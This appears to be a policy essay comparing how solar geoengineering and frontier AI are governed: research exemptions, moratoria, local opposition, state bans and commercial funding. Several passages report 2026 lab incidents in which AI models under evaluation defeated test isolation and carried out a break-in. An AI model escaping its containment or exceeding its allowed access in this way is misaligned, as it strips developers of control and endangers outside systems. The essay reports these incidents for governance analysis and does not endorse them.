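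Geoengineers can assume that laboratory research is safer than deployment, but AI companies cannot, because they deliberately remove safeguards for some of their tests. Anthropic says that the protections on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in the three incidents the company reported in July. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how the company authorises weaker safeguards during an evaluation. How it does so matters to people outside the company, even if it never sells them the model.

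### Europe's exemption for research

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This exemption, in Article 2(8), has a sensible aim, because universities and small companies could hardly experiment if every prototype had to comply with the whole law. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the law's requirements.

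Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

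Some lawyers think the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during testing, and its wording gives them a good deal of support. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype that did most of the damage. The exception for real-world testing does not fit well either, because it seems to describe a test planned to take place outside the laboratory, whereas these companies intended to stay inside a simulation.

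Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking have suggested another route, which is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this, because the Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks covers risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models powerful enough to fall under that duty. OpenAI's first account says that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the incident alongside a "pre-release" model, which implies that Sol had already been released. If Sol was on the European market by then, an exemption for work before release does not fit it well.

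The Commission would probably have a stronger case against a model already available to the public with safeguards than against a more capable prototype that nobody outside OpenAI knew about.

The exemption also gives AI companies a reason to call their work research, because research faces fewer rules. This is the reverse of the incentive that worried Parson and Keith, which was for geoengineers to deny that their work was geoengineering in order to avoid extra rules. The London framework, like the European exemption, treats research more favorably than other activities, but its drafters saw the need to check whether an activity really was research and listed criteria for doing so. The AI Act has no comparable list.

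Such a list would be most useful for internal deployment. A company that has its model write ordinary business software for six months is using the model, even if the company also learns from the work. If the model spends those six months designing experiments for the next model instead, the company can plausibly call the work research. The Act also counts a developer's own use of an AI system as putting it into service only if that use is in the EU, so employees in San Francisco could work with a model for a year without triggering that provision.

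### What could replace the indoor–outdoor line

A regulator could judge a step by the features that make it dangerous to outsiders, rather than by whether it is called "research." Those features might include the model's access to networks, how long it acts without supervision, how many people it could affect, and whether anyone can undo the step.

| Step | Network access | Autonomy | People exposed | Can it be undone? |
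|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal AI research | Often restricted, but controls can fail | High if agents run experiments alone | Few directly, many through later models | Use can stop, but its results remain |
| Evaluation on the internet | Yes | Usually high | Anyone with a system the model can reach | The test can stop, but copied data stays copied |
| Release to selected customers | The company and customer decide | The company can limit it | Customers and the people they affect | Access can end |
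| Published weights | The user decides | The user decides | Potentially everyone | No |

Network access is the closest substitute for the line between indoor and outdoor experiments, and engineers can check it before a test begins. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. At OpenAI, however, the models defeated the isolation. A useful rule would therefore have to be based on what a model could reach if it tried, and testers would have to verify this themselves rather than rely on the instructions. Some tests may need a live connection to be realistic, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of when that realism is worth the risk. Network access works less well as a criterion for published weights, because someone can use a downloaded model on a disconnected computer to plan an attack.

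Autonomy is a better criterion for identifying internal research. It distinguishes a chatbot that waits for an engineer to approve each action from a group of agents that runs experiments all night. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave the models plenty of time to go wrong. But autonomy increases gradually, so a limit of one hour or ten would be somewhat arbitrary. The criterion also misses a dishonest customer who personally approves every harmful step, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot control how much autonomy other people give the model.

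The number of people exposed is a good way to compare a limited release with a public one, but it is much less helpful for models kept inside a company. OpenAI's prototype was designed to expose nobody outside the company, so a regulator who relied on the plan would have put it in the safest category. Counting everyone who might be affected if containment failed would instead make almost every powerful model appear to threaten millions of people, including one stored unused on a server.

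Publishing a model's weights cannot be reversed, so it is the step that needs the most scrutiny beforehand, and companies have a reason to try a limited release first. ARIA follows the same logic in requiring that outdoor experiments have short-lived and reversible effects. But switching off an AI model does not necessarily reverse what it has done. OpenAI could quarantine its prototype in July but could not undo the break-in. The effects of internal research are even harder to reverse, because a company might not be able to trace everything in a new model that an older one had influenced.

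Network access and reversibility are probably best used together, since the risky evaluation can be identified by network access and published weights by reversibility. Before each step, a company could record what the model could reach if its controls failed and what the company could still undo afterwards. It could then decide how closely to supervise internal work based on the model's autonomy. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to treat its training runs in May as possible outdoor experiments, because the training environment relied on an internal service with its own internet connection.

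## Moratoria, bans and public opposition

A moratorium has to specify what it prohibits, so it depends on a workable line between research and deployment. Since 2010, governments and campaigners have drawn that line for solar geoengineering at different points. Some want to stop only deployment, others want to stop outdoor tests too, and three American states have outlawed releases altogether. Most of these attempts have no legal force. Even so, nobody has tried to cool the planet on a large scale, whereas AI companies have kept training stronger models despite more than three years of calls to stop.

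### The 2010 decision that people call a ban

In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a paragraph inviting governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to consider guidance on geoengineering. The guidance says that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and people have properly considered the risks. It applies for as long as the world lacks effective global controls. Campaigners still describe the paragraph, which appears in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, as a moratorium, but the text is much weaker than that.

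A government that considered this guidance and then rejected it would still have done what the parties invited it to do. The United States never ratified the convention and so is not a party, but the invitation also extends to governments that are not parties.

The exception covers small research studies only if they are needed to gather specific data, are preceded by a thorough assessment of their possible environmental effects, and take place "in a controlled setting". A laboratory clearly qualifies as a controlled setting, but the parties did not settle whether a balloon experiment in the stratosphere does.

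In 2012 the convention's parties asked governments to report what they had done about the guidance. They also conceded that governments had no common understanding of where global controls should be placed. The secretariat wrote to governments in 2013 and 2015, and published replies from five of the more than 190 parties (Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia).

The parties returned to the subject in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024) reaffirms the 2010 paragraph and urges parties to ensure its implementation. ETC Group, a campaign organisation, welcomed this in *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) as going further than the original. It does, since "urges" is stronger than "invites", but the paragraph that governments are now urged to implement is still an invitation to consider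 guidance. The parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026. The Convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) names synthetic biology and invasive species among the scientific topics of the new decisions, but not geoengineering, though the list is not exhaustive.

Calling the decision a ban may have had some effect, because a minister who believes a ban exists might act accordingly. But this protection is fragile, because a company's lawyer could find the actual wording in a few minutes.

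### Failed resolutions in Nairobi

The UN Environment Assembly has failed to agree even on studying geoengineering. In 2019, Switzerland and its partners asked for a UN assessment but withdrew the request after opposition from countries including the United States and Saudi Arabia. Switzerland tried again in 2024, proposing an expert group on the "risks and opportunities" of SRM. *Managing the Security Risks of Geoengineering* (Sikorsky and Ellison, 2025) reports that African countries responded by proposing to ban it. Neither proposal was adopted, and even a small compromise on a public repository of information collapsed.

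*UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) reports that solar geoengineering was not on the formal agenda at the next UN Environment Assembly, in December 2025, and that no country submitted a draft resolution. Delegates and campaigners discussed it in corridors and at side events instead.

Supporters of a treaty often cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sikorsky and Ellison point out that governments signed it in 1987, thirteen years after the UN Environment Programme began studying the problem. A united group of powerful countries backed it, and industry had substitutes to sell. The programme published its first study of geoengineering in 2023, so the same pace would produce a treaty in 2036, and the countries that matter are much less united.

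### Non-use, or a pause that allows research

In January 2022 a group of mostly European scholars proposed that governments commit themselves to not using solar geoengineering at all. They argue that institutions as they exist today cannot govern it fairly and effectively at planetary scale. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign asks governments for five commitments:

1. No public funding for developing the technology.
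2. No outdoor experiments.
3. No patents.
4. No deployment, including of technology that others have developed.
5. No support for solar geoengineering as a policy option in international institutions.

African environment ministers called for the non-use of solar geoengineering in 2023. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* reports that they did so again in July 2025. The agreement is still a proposal, and the campaign for it was collecting academics' signatures in 2026.

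The demands on funding and patents would each be less effective without the other. If governments stopped funding research but still granted patents, the work would shift to philanthropists and start-ups, who disclose less and answer to fewer people. Refusing patents would make the field less attractive to investors, but a company could still keep its methods secret and sell its services to a government. The demand to ban outdoor experiments would also rule out very small tests, which Parson and Keith wanted to allow below a set limit, alongside a moratorium on large ones.

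In December 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment, continued scope for responsible research, and a review of the evidence every five to ten years. Their advice drew on *Solar radiation modification* (2024), an evidence review by SAPEA, a consortium of European academies. The review's chairs admitted that some members of the working group do research that others think governments should prohibit. The reviewers noted that research can create momentum towards deployment, but it can also make people more reluctant to deploy, and it can rule out methods that would not work.

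European governments have since moved towards the advisers' view. In 2026 the Council of the EU called for a moratorium on deployment, and the British government opposed deployment while supporting research. Restraint on deployment is probably the most politically realistic form of restraint, because it does not require anyone to stop anything they are already doing.

A moratorium of this kind needs rules for ending it. In *Hazy Ideas*, Gilman proposes an unusually detailed set of ten conditions in three groups. One group requires a climate emergency, including warming that stays above 2.0–2.5°C for five to ten years despite the greatest feasible effort to cut emissions. Another requires scientists to be more than 90% confident about the global and regional effects of a specific programme. The third requires a ratified international framework with powers over liability and compensation. All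 ten conditions would have to be met, and even then governments would only reopen the question.

A reader of Gilman's essay pointed out that if a group of oil-producing states refused to cut emissions, the world would never have made the greatest feasible effort, so the condition would not be met even if crops were dying and ice sheets collapsing. The countries that had caused the emergency could then block the country with the strongest case for cooling. Gilman wants a pause, but conditions this strict come close to a permanent ban, and a desperate government would probably ignore them.

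### State bans with criminal penalties

American states have passed the toughest laws. In 2024, Tennessee banned the intentional release of substances into the atmosphere "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather ...". Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. Violating Florida's ban is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000.

None of these states was home to the best-known American experiments, and their legislators were often responding to the unfounded "chemtrails" theory, which holds that aircraft trails are secretly sprayed chemicals. Sikorsky and Ellison describe a wave of state bills that mix this theory with discussion of cooling the planet. The theory therefore partly explains why the states with the strictest rules on solar geoengineering adopted them.

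The laws are also poorly targeted. Tennessee's wording covers cloud seeding, an old practice with local effects, and has no exemption for small studies. A scientist who released a kilogram of particles to study their chemistry could still argue that the purpose was research and that nobody expected it to change the temperature. But a prosecutor might disagree, and few universities would want to risk a court case. A state ban also cannot keep out particles released elsewhere.

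### A sprayer on an aircraft carrier

On 2 April 2024, a team led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the flight deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier, now a museum, in Alameda on San Francisco Bay. The team wanted to test whether a sprayer that worked indoors would still produce particles of the right size in moving, humid air. It measured the plume with instruments placed along the deck and did not try to brighten any clouds.

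The organisers had kept the plan quiet because they feared critics would try to stop it, but they let a *New York Times* reporter watch. The newspaper published its story that day. According to Sikorsky and Ellison, the city council had not known the details beforehand. The law did not require the team to inform the council.

In May the city told the team to stop while it looked into health and safety, and officials said the museum's lease did not cover the experiment. The city then hired consultants, who found no significant risk to people nearby or to wildlife. But in June the council voted unanimously against letting the work resume.

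The consultants' finding rules out the simplest explanation, that the council thought the salt was dangerous. Council members had learned from a newspaper about a project with possible global implications, and they had little reason to approve the test or take responsibility for it. The city's residents would bear any small risk and publicity from the test, while any benefit would be spread over the whole world and arrive decades later, if at all.

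E&E News reported in July 2025 that the researchers had also been planning a much larger study, which the council had not heard about. It would have tried to produce clouds over an area of ocean larger than Puerto Rico. That plan does not make the spraying on the Hornet harmful, but it was reasonable for people to ask what the small test was leading to, and the team knew at least part of the answer.

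### Does early engagement help?

Sikorsky and Ellison think that thorough engagement beforehand would have helped in Alameda, and that secrecy harms even people who want the technology. David Keith drew the opposite lesson from Sweden, where opposition stopped the SCoPEx equipment flight in 2021. He said that next time "we won't be open in the same way".

The Alameda case is strong evidence against secrecy. The team avoided protest only until people learned of the test, and the secrecy itself then became a grievance. The case is much weaker evidence for engagement, because the council might have rejected the test even if the scientists had come to it a year earlier.

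The Swedish case is weaker evidence against public engagement than Keith's remark suggests. SCoPEx's plans were public, and journalists wrote about them for years. But the Saami Council complained that nobody had consulted Indigenous people before choosing a launch site in northern Sweden. Opponents around the world heard about the project before its organizers engaged the people nearest the site, which is probably the worst order.

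SPICE is some evidence in favour of public engagement, since most participants in its public discussions accepted the hose test. But the organisers had recruited these participants, and campaign groups were not persuaded.

The best evidence that outdoor work can win acceptance comes from Australia. Since 2020, scientists led by Daniel Harrison of Southern Cross University have sprayed seawater over parts of the Great Barrier Reef to test whether brighter clouds could shade the corals. They have involved the reef's Traditional Owners and have met much less opposition than the American team did with similar equipment. Engagement may not explain the difference, because the Australians present their work as protecting a particular reef, and people who live near it would benefit if it worked, whereas nobody in Alameda had a comparable reason to want the test.

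Early engagement probably both gives opponents time to organise and gives other people a chance to agree to a limited test on terms they understand. Which effect matters more seems to depend on whether local people benefit from the test. SAPEA found that most planned outdoor experiments had met opposition and ended in postponement, cancellation or refusal, so a team that engages early should expect refusal fairly often. If the team is not prepared to accept a refusal, it is informing people of a decision rather than asking for their consent.

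AI research has no real equivalent of the USS Hornet, the docked ship in Alameda, California, where the city council stopped a marine cloud brightening experiment. A city council can refuse permission for a data centre, and some have, usually because of electricity, water or noise. But a council cannot choose which models a company trains in a data centre, and a company that is refused permission can build somewhere else.

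### Why nobody has cooled the planet

There may never have been a case in which somebody could have deployed solar geoengineering on a large scale, wanted to, and held back because others would disapprove. Without such a case, we can't test whether the absence of large-scale deployment is due to a norm, an informal rule that people keep because they expect others to condemn them for breaking it.

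Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, assessed who could cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. The programme would release between one and ten million tonnes of sulphur a year and need from fewer than a hundred to several hundred special aircraft. About ten states have, or could build, the aerospace industry for this: the United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil, Japan, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The programme would also need secure airfields in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, which six of the ten already have.

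Horton and colleagues think private companies are unlikely to carry out the programme by themselves. The largest corporations and richest individuals might be able to afford the cost, which is tens of billions of dollars a year. But aircraft manufacturers depend so heavily on their governments that they would be very unlikely to build the planes against a government's wishes. If other countries strongly objected, only the United States and China would be powerful enough to continue. Horton and colleagues do not recommend the programme, because it would cool the planet by about 0.5°C per decade, more than twice as fast as it is now warming.

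The Salata Institute similarly concluded in November 2026 that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate. Many climate researchers disagree. In a *New Scientist* poll cited by an opinion piece on HeraldNet, two-thirds expected somebody to attempt large-scale deployment by 2100, and more than half thought a "rogue actor" would drive it. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. Horton and colleagues assume that the United States and China will stay far ahead of everyone else until at least mid-century and make no prediction beyond that, while the poll covers the whole century.

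Their count also applies only to a large, fast, global programme. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* explains that a programme over the Arctic and Antarctic could work at lower altitudes with modified aircraft, which would make it feasible for more countries.

Belgium has not deployed solar geoengineering because it lacks the capability, but the United States, China and France could have started designing aircraft years ago. The likelier reason they have held back is that no government has seen much to gain. SRM360's *Unilateral deployment* argues that even powerful countries would face constraints that reduce their incentive to act alone.

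One constraint is that a deploying country would be blamed for the next flood within hours, even though scientists might need decades to prove that its programme had cooled the surface. Sikorsky and Ellison give examples of such accusations when nobody had deployed anything. Iranian politicians regularly accuse Israel and other enemies of stealing their country's rain, and a Chinese disinformation campaign attributed the 2023 wildfires on Maui to an American "weather weapon".

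Another objection is the length of the commitment. CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026) summarises a June article in the *Guardian* by the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert, Julia Slingo, Michael Mann and Valérie Masson-Delmotte. They warned that a programme would be very expensive and that governments would have to keep it going for a century or more. The expense is debatable, since Horton and colleagues think the major economies could easily afford it. But few politicians would want to start a programme that their successors could not safely stop.

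These explanations are enough to account for the lack of large-scale deployment, even without a norm. The norm does seem to work on a much smaller scale. The SCoPEx team had a balloon, money and a launch site, but gave up a physically harmless flight because other people disapproved. The norm may also have indirectly helped prevent large-scale deployment. Scientists mostly avoided the subject before 2006, and if they had not, some government might have suitable aircraft by now.

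If this is right, restraint could fail fairly quickly once a powerful state decided it had something to gain. In November 2026 Lazard found that states and companies increasingly appear to pursue these technologies for a strategic edge. The finding is tentative because it comes from a collection of six articles whose authors inferred the positions of states and industries from public information, and the collection describes their interests as still unformed but changing quickly. It still matters, because the aircraft have probably gone unbuilt mainly because powerful states have not seen anything to gain from them.

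### Four attempts to stop AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. More than 30,000 people signed. No company announced a pause in response, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched the AI company xAI that July.

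Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. This did not show that the open letter calling for a pause in AI training had worked, because OpenAI had its own reasons for the timing, and it released GPT-5 in 2025. Similarly, the absence of large-scale geoengineering does not by itself show that moratoria or public opposition prevented it.

The institute's next major attempt, in October 2025, was a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for doing so. These two conditions are much the same as two of Gilman's three groups, and are equally hard to measure. The statement did not specify who would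 judge whether a consensus existed.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a more modest letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate stop. Their request addressed a weakness in the earlier appeals, since no government could have checked whether a pause was being kept. The letter is also harder to dismiss as the complaint of outsiders, because its signers would lose money if their companies slowed down.

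The fourth attempt is the only one that could bind a company. Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The strategy resembles that of the city of Alameda, which used an ordinary power over a lease because no law on geoengineering existed. But a judge would have to extend consumer and competition law much further beyond its usual use than Alameda extended its lease, and the companies can afford to litigate for years.

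### The price of not knowing

People who favour a geoengineering moratorium argue that some technologies are too dangerous to keep ready for use. Once a government owns the aircraft, a crisis or an election could be enough for it to deploy them, and no institution could stop it fairly. They also argue that a moratorium would remove a tempting excuse for not cutting emissions, and that lifting it later would mean only that time had been lost.

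Delaying research might be dangerous. If scientists don't study solar geoengineering, a frightened government could still use it after a catastrophic heatwave, with untested equipment and poor knowledge of how it will affect the monsoon. Sikorsky and Ellison argue that refusing to look at geoengineering makes chaotic attempts by unregulated actors more likely. Many of the best arguments against deployment also come from research. Modellers found, for example, that injecting particles in only one hemisphere could shift tropical rainfall, so a government that wants to avoid harming its neighbours now knows to avoid this.

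A moratorium on deployment alone avoids most of this harm. The main disagreement is about outdoor tests. Scientists can learn a good deal from models and volcanic eruptions, but they can't use either to find out whether a sprayer makes particles of the right size at sea. Opponents answer that nobody needs to know this unless people intend to use the sprayer. They are right about engineering tests, but their argument is weaker for measurements that might reveal a danger to the ozone layer.

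The case for a pause in AI is that companies do not yet know how to make very capable models reliably safe, as the break-ins of summer 2026 suggest. A pause would give researchers time to find better methods and governments time to build inspectorates. Opponents fear that only careful developers would stop. They also warn that computing power and better training methods would accumulate during a pause, so progress afterwards might come in one large jump.

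The harm a ban does by preventing study is probably smaller in AI than in solar geoengineering. If companies stopped training larger models, researchers could still study today's models, and would understand them much better after a year. Geoengineering researchers barred from outdoor tests would have nothing comparable to study. However, some AI failures may appear only in models more capable than today's, and nobody can study those failures without building such models.

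A pause on AI that still allowed research would be much harder to define than the one European governments want for geoengineering, because training a stronger model is both the research and what people fear.

### The conditions AI lacks

| What has favoured restraint | Solar geoengineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | No government has announced a plan to deploy | Customers, investors and armed forces all want better models |
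| Few capable actors | About ten states for a large, fast programme | A few companies lead, but others follow within months |
| Dependence on governments | Aircraft makers would need at least tacit approval | Companies can train a model without asking |
| Danger to whoever goes first | Blame for bad weather, and a commitment lasting generations | The leader gains customers and influence |
| Slow, visible preparation | Years of building aircraft | Data centres are visible, but their purpose is not |

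AI comes closest to meeting the condition that there be few capable actors. Only a handful of firms can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, a narrower bottleneck than the aerospace industry. A small group of governments could therefore restrict the largest training runs if they chose to. The bottleneck will matter less as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, which is a reason to act early.

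A moratorium on frontier AI is harder to sustain than one on solar geoengineering, at least while national leaders think the main risk comes from a rival's model rather than their own. If China cooled the planet by 1°C, the United States would have less reason to do the same, since it would already be living in the cooler climate. If a Chinese company built a much stronger AI model, American companies and the Pentagon would want one more urgently than before. A country can therefore benefit from letting others go first in geoengineering, while waiting in AI would put it at a disadvantage.

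That belief could change if leaders came to think that a model might escape its developers' control. They would then see danger in going first, as governments apparently do with stratospheric aerosols. Until then, a voluntary pause in AI requires companies and countries to give up something they want very much, which the geoengineering moratoria have never required of anyone powerful.

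## Commercial money and the speed of research

Much of the restraint in solar geoengineering has depended on who funded the research and where it was done. The British research councils controlled the money for SPICE's balloon, and the SCoPEx scientists worked for a university that cared about its reputation. The *Workshop Report* (2024) from Reflective, a non-profit that promotes research on stratospheric aerosols, describes a field based mostly in universities and funded almost entirely by philanthropists and public bodies.

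Grants and scientific publishing give people outside a research project some influence over it. Grants come with conditions, and a scientist who ignores colleagues may struggle to publish or to win the next grant. Investors set conditions too, but they mainly want a return, which secrecy often protects, and customers want the product. A project funded by investment or sales can therefore ignore most of geoengineering's codes and review panels without breaking any law.

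### Iron dust and cooling credits

Russ George, an American businessman, led the iron-dust project off British Columbia in July 2012. A Haida village paid for it, so Undark's *How One Company Wants to Make Geoengineering Profitable* (2025) is only partly right to describe it as a unilateral decision. Canadian investigators searched the project's offices the following year, long after the dust had sunk. Governments had already agreed under the London Convention how to assess research on ocean fertilisation, but George's backers did not need a research council's approval.

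Discouraging buyers may have worked better. According to DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026), several American start-ups had planned to sell carbon credits from ocean fertilisation before governments agreed in 2013 to allow research but not commerce. The agreement was still not in force in 2024, so it probably worked mainly by making the credits hard to sell.

Make Sunsets, a two-person American company, launches weather balloons that each hold about a kilogram of sulphur dioxide, and sells "cooling credits" directly to the public online. Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* (2025) explains that the company treats a gram of sulphur in the stratosphere as offsetting roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide. But the sulphur lasts only a couple of years, so a buyer would have to keep paying to offset the same tonne.

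The launches' physical effect is tiny. Rivero reports in *Private companies have raised millions to block the sun* that the company released just over 240 pounds (about 109 kg) of sulphur dioxide in one year, half of which is sulphur by mass. Keith and colleagues assumed a forcing of 5 × 10⁻⁷ W/m² per tonne of sulphur, so the year's launches would cause about 3 × 10⁻⁸ W/m². Parson and Keith's lower limit is nearly forty times higher, so their scheme would have allowed the launches if the company had given notice and published its results.

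Make Sunsets launched its first balloons in Mexico in 2022 without seeking permission. The Mexican government responded by announcing a ban on solar geoengineering experiments, which would also apply to university scientists. The company continued launching in the United States and, by its own count, had released 213 balloons by February 2026.

American federal regulators mostly asked for information about the launches. The Environmental Protection Agency demanded it in April 2025, because sulphur dioxide is a regulated air pollutant. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration can require a report but cannot refuse permission. Neither agency was funding the launches, so neither could suspend a grant.

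Make Sunsets may run out of money before anyone stops it. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the company had raised more than $1.2 million from venture capital firms. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December that it had 13 months of cash left.

### Stardust's money and timetable

Stardust has raised more than sixty times as much as Make Sunsets had by 2024. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, put its total funding at $75 million in September 2026. Lowercarbon Capital, a climate investment firm, led the October 2025 round that raised $60 million of this. Yanai Yedvab and Amyad Spector, nuclear physicists who had worked for the Israeli government, founded Stardust in March 2023 with Eli Waxman, an astrophysicist.

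Venture capital firms generally aim to deliver returns within about a dozen years, and Stardust's early plans fitted that period. *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun* (Mathiesen and Hiar, 2025) describes a confidential presentation that the company showed investors in 2023. In it, Stardust scheduled a "gradual temperature reduction demonstration" for 2027, a large-scale demonstration for 2030 and full global deployment for 2035, when it expected revenue of $1.5 billion a year.

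Stardust says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking. But its investors will probably lose their money if governments decide never to cool the planet, whereas ARIA could count the same decision as a useful result of its research.

### What became of Pasztor's advice

Stardust hired Janos Pasztor, a former UN official, as an independent consultant in 2024. He gave away the fee, and says in *Governance Recommendations for the For-Profit SAI Startup "Stardust"* that he accepted the job on condition that his report would be public. He thought it was more useful to ask how such companies should behave while governments had no rules for them than to ask whether they should exist.

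The table compares his main recommendations with what Stardust has done since. It draws on Mathiesen and Hiar and on two later articles by Hiar, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (2026) and *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (2026).

| Pasztor's recommendation | What Stardust did |
|---|---|
| Say that emissions cuts come first and governments decide on deployment | Largely followed, on its website and in its papers |
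| Support a moratorium on deployment | Not followed, though it calls deployment premature |
| Publish a code of conduct | Followed in April 2026, about 19 months after his report |
| Open the work to outside scientists | Partly followed; it kept the particle secret until May 2026 and asked scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements |
| Announce small outdoor tests beforehand | Disputed at the time; it did not announce its early flights, but did announce tests planned for 2026 |
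| Make patents available to governments or the public | A general promise to serve the public interest, with no commitment to share them |

Stardust most readily accepted the advice that cost its investors little. It hopes to sell to governments, so it loses nothing by saying that governments should decide. Supporting a moratorium or giving away its patents could reduce investors' returns, and it has done neither. On the moratorium, Yedvab said it was generally not for companies to tell policymakers which mechanisms to adopt.

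In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, Pasztor calls the code's principles welcome but insufficient, and says that without details of how Stardust applies each one they are "more PR than real transparency". DSG's *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM* adds that Stardust published the principles after years of work, so they could not have guided that work. It also warns that people may start asking whether a company meets its own standards and forget to ask who should have written them. Much of the argument over Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause was likewise about whether the company had met its own standards.

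The disclosure in May 2026 was more useful because it allowed scientists to make specific criticisms. Stardust revealed that its particles are spheres of amorphous silica, about half a micron across, and that it is developing a second version with a calcium carbonate core. In SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, David Keith praises the work on coatings but thinks the method of dispersing the particles is still a few orders of magnitude short of practical use. Two patent and climate specialists from Lisbon found the amount of detail unusual for a company, while the climate scientist Daniele Visioni called the results patchy and overconfident.

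Stardust has also brought in some outside researchers. The University of Leeds' *Scientific advisory for Solar Radiation Modification* describes a project, begun in early 2026, in which Piers Forster, Dan Marsh and their team model how the choice of particle affects the climate. The field has so few experts that Stardust, the largest private developer, and ARIA, the main public funder, both rely on Forster, who also leads ARIA's oversight committee.

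### Flights, patents and specifications

Stardust has described its early outdoor work in several ways. In the 2023 presentation, it told investors that it had run low-altitude experiments with "test particles" and showed photographs of a light aircraft trailing a white plume. In 2025, it told Undark that it had made "a few outdoor aerial checks" of its dispersal system without releasing its own aerosols. According to SRM360's *Stardust*, the company has since said that the activities were "measurement equipment system checks" using materials such as the white smoke from air shows, not outdoor geoengineering experiments.

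These descriptions may refer to different flights and may all be accurate, but Stardust's work was described to investors as experiments and to everyone else as checks. SRM360 still included the work in its tracker because Stardust had apparently tested equipment outdoors to advance the technology. An expert at Tel Aviv University told Mathiesen and Hiar that the tests broke no Israeli law, as long as the substance was not a pollutant.

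Stardust planned its next tests for as early as April 2026. *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025) reports that a modified plane would fly at about 18 km, draw in stratospheric air and expose the particles to it inside the aircraft, releasing almost nothing. In February 2026 Yedvab told DW that the company would not test outdoors for now. Stardust appears to have made that decision by itself, so it could reverse it just as easily.

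Its patents differ from trade secrets because patent offices normally publish an application within about 18 months, whereas a company can keep a trade secret indefinitely. Participants in the Reflective workshop doubted that patents were the main problem. They were more interested in "target product profiles", which are specifications that public bodies would write for any cooling technology before companies tried to sell one.

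In April 2026, Stardust published proposed safety and controllability requirements for any stratospheric system and said they also guide its own research (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026). The company has also proposed giving each batch of particles an identifying signature so that inspectors could trace it. Kushnir, Spector and two others (2026) argue in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools any decision would need.

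Traceable particles could be useful, especially if countries began accusing one another of secret releases. But Thompson (2026) points out in *Reading the Signals* that Stardust is patenting the tagging technique and is well placed to supply the particles. If governments adopted Stardust's proposals, the resulting standard might favour its product over ordinary sulphur. Similarly, AI companies wrote the first safety frameworks, and legislators then built on them.

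### Who pays for frontier AI

Investors and customers pay for nearly all frontier AI research, so a research council could not stop a training run by cancelling a grant. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and raise money from shareholders, while Google and Meta can also draw on advertising revenue.

Far more money is involved in frontier AI than in geoengineering. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, which implies costs of about $21 billion. That is about $227 million a day, so Stardust's $75 million would cover about eight hours.

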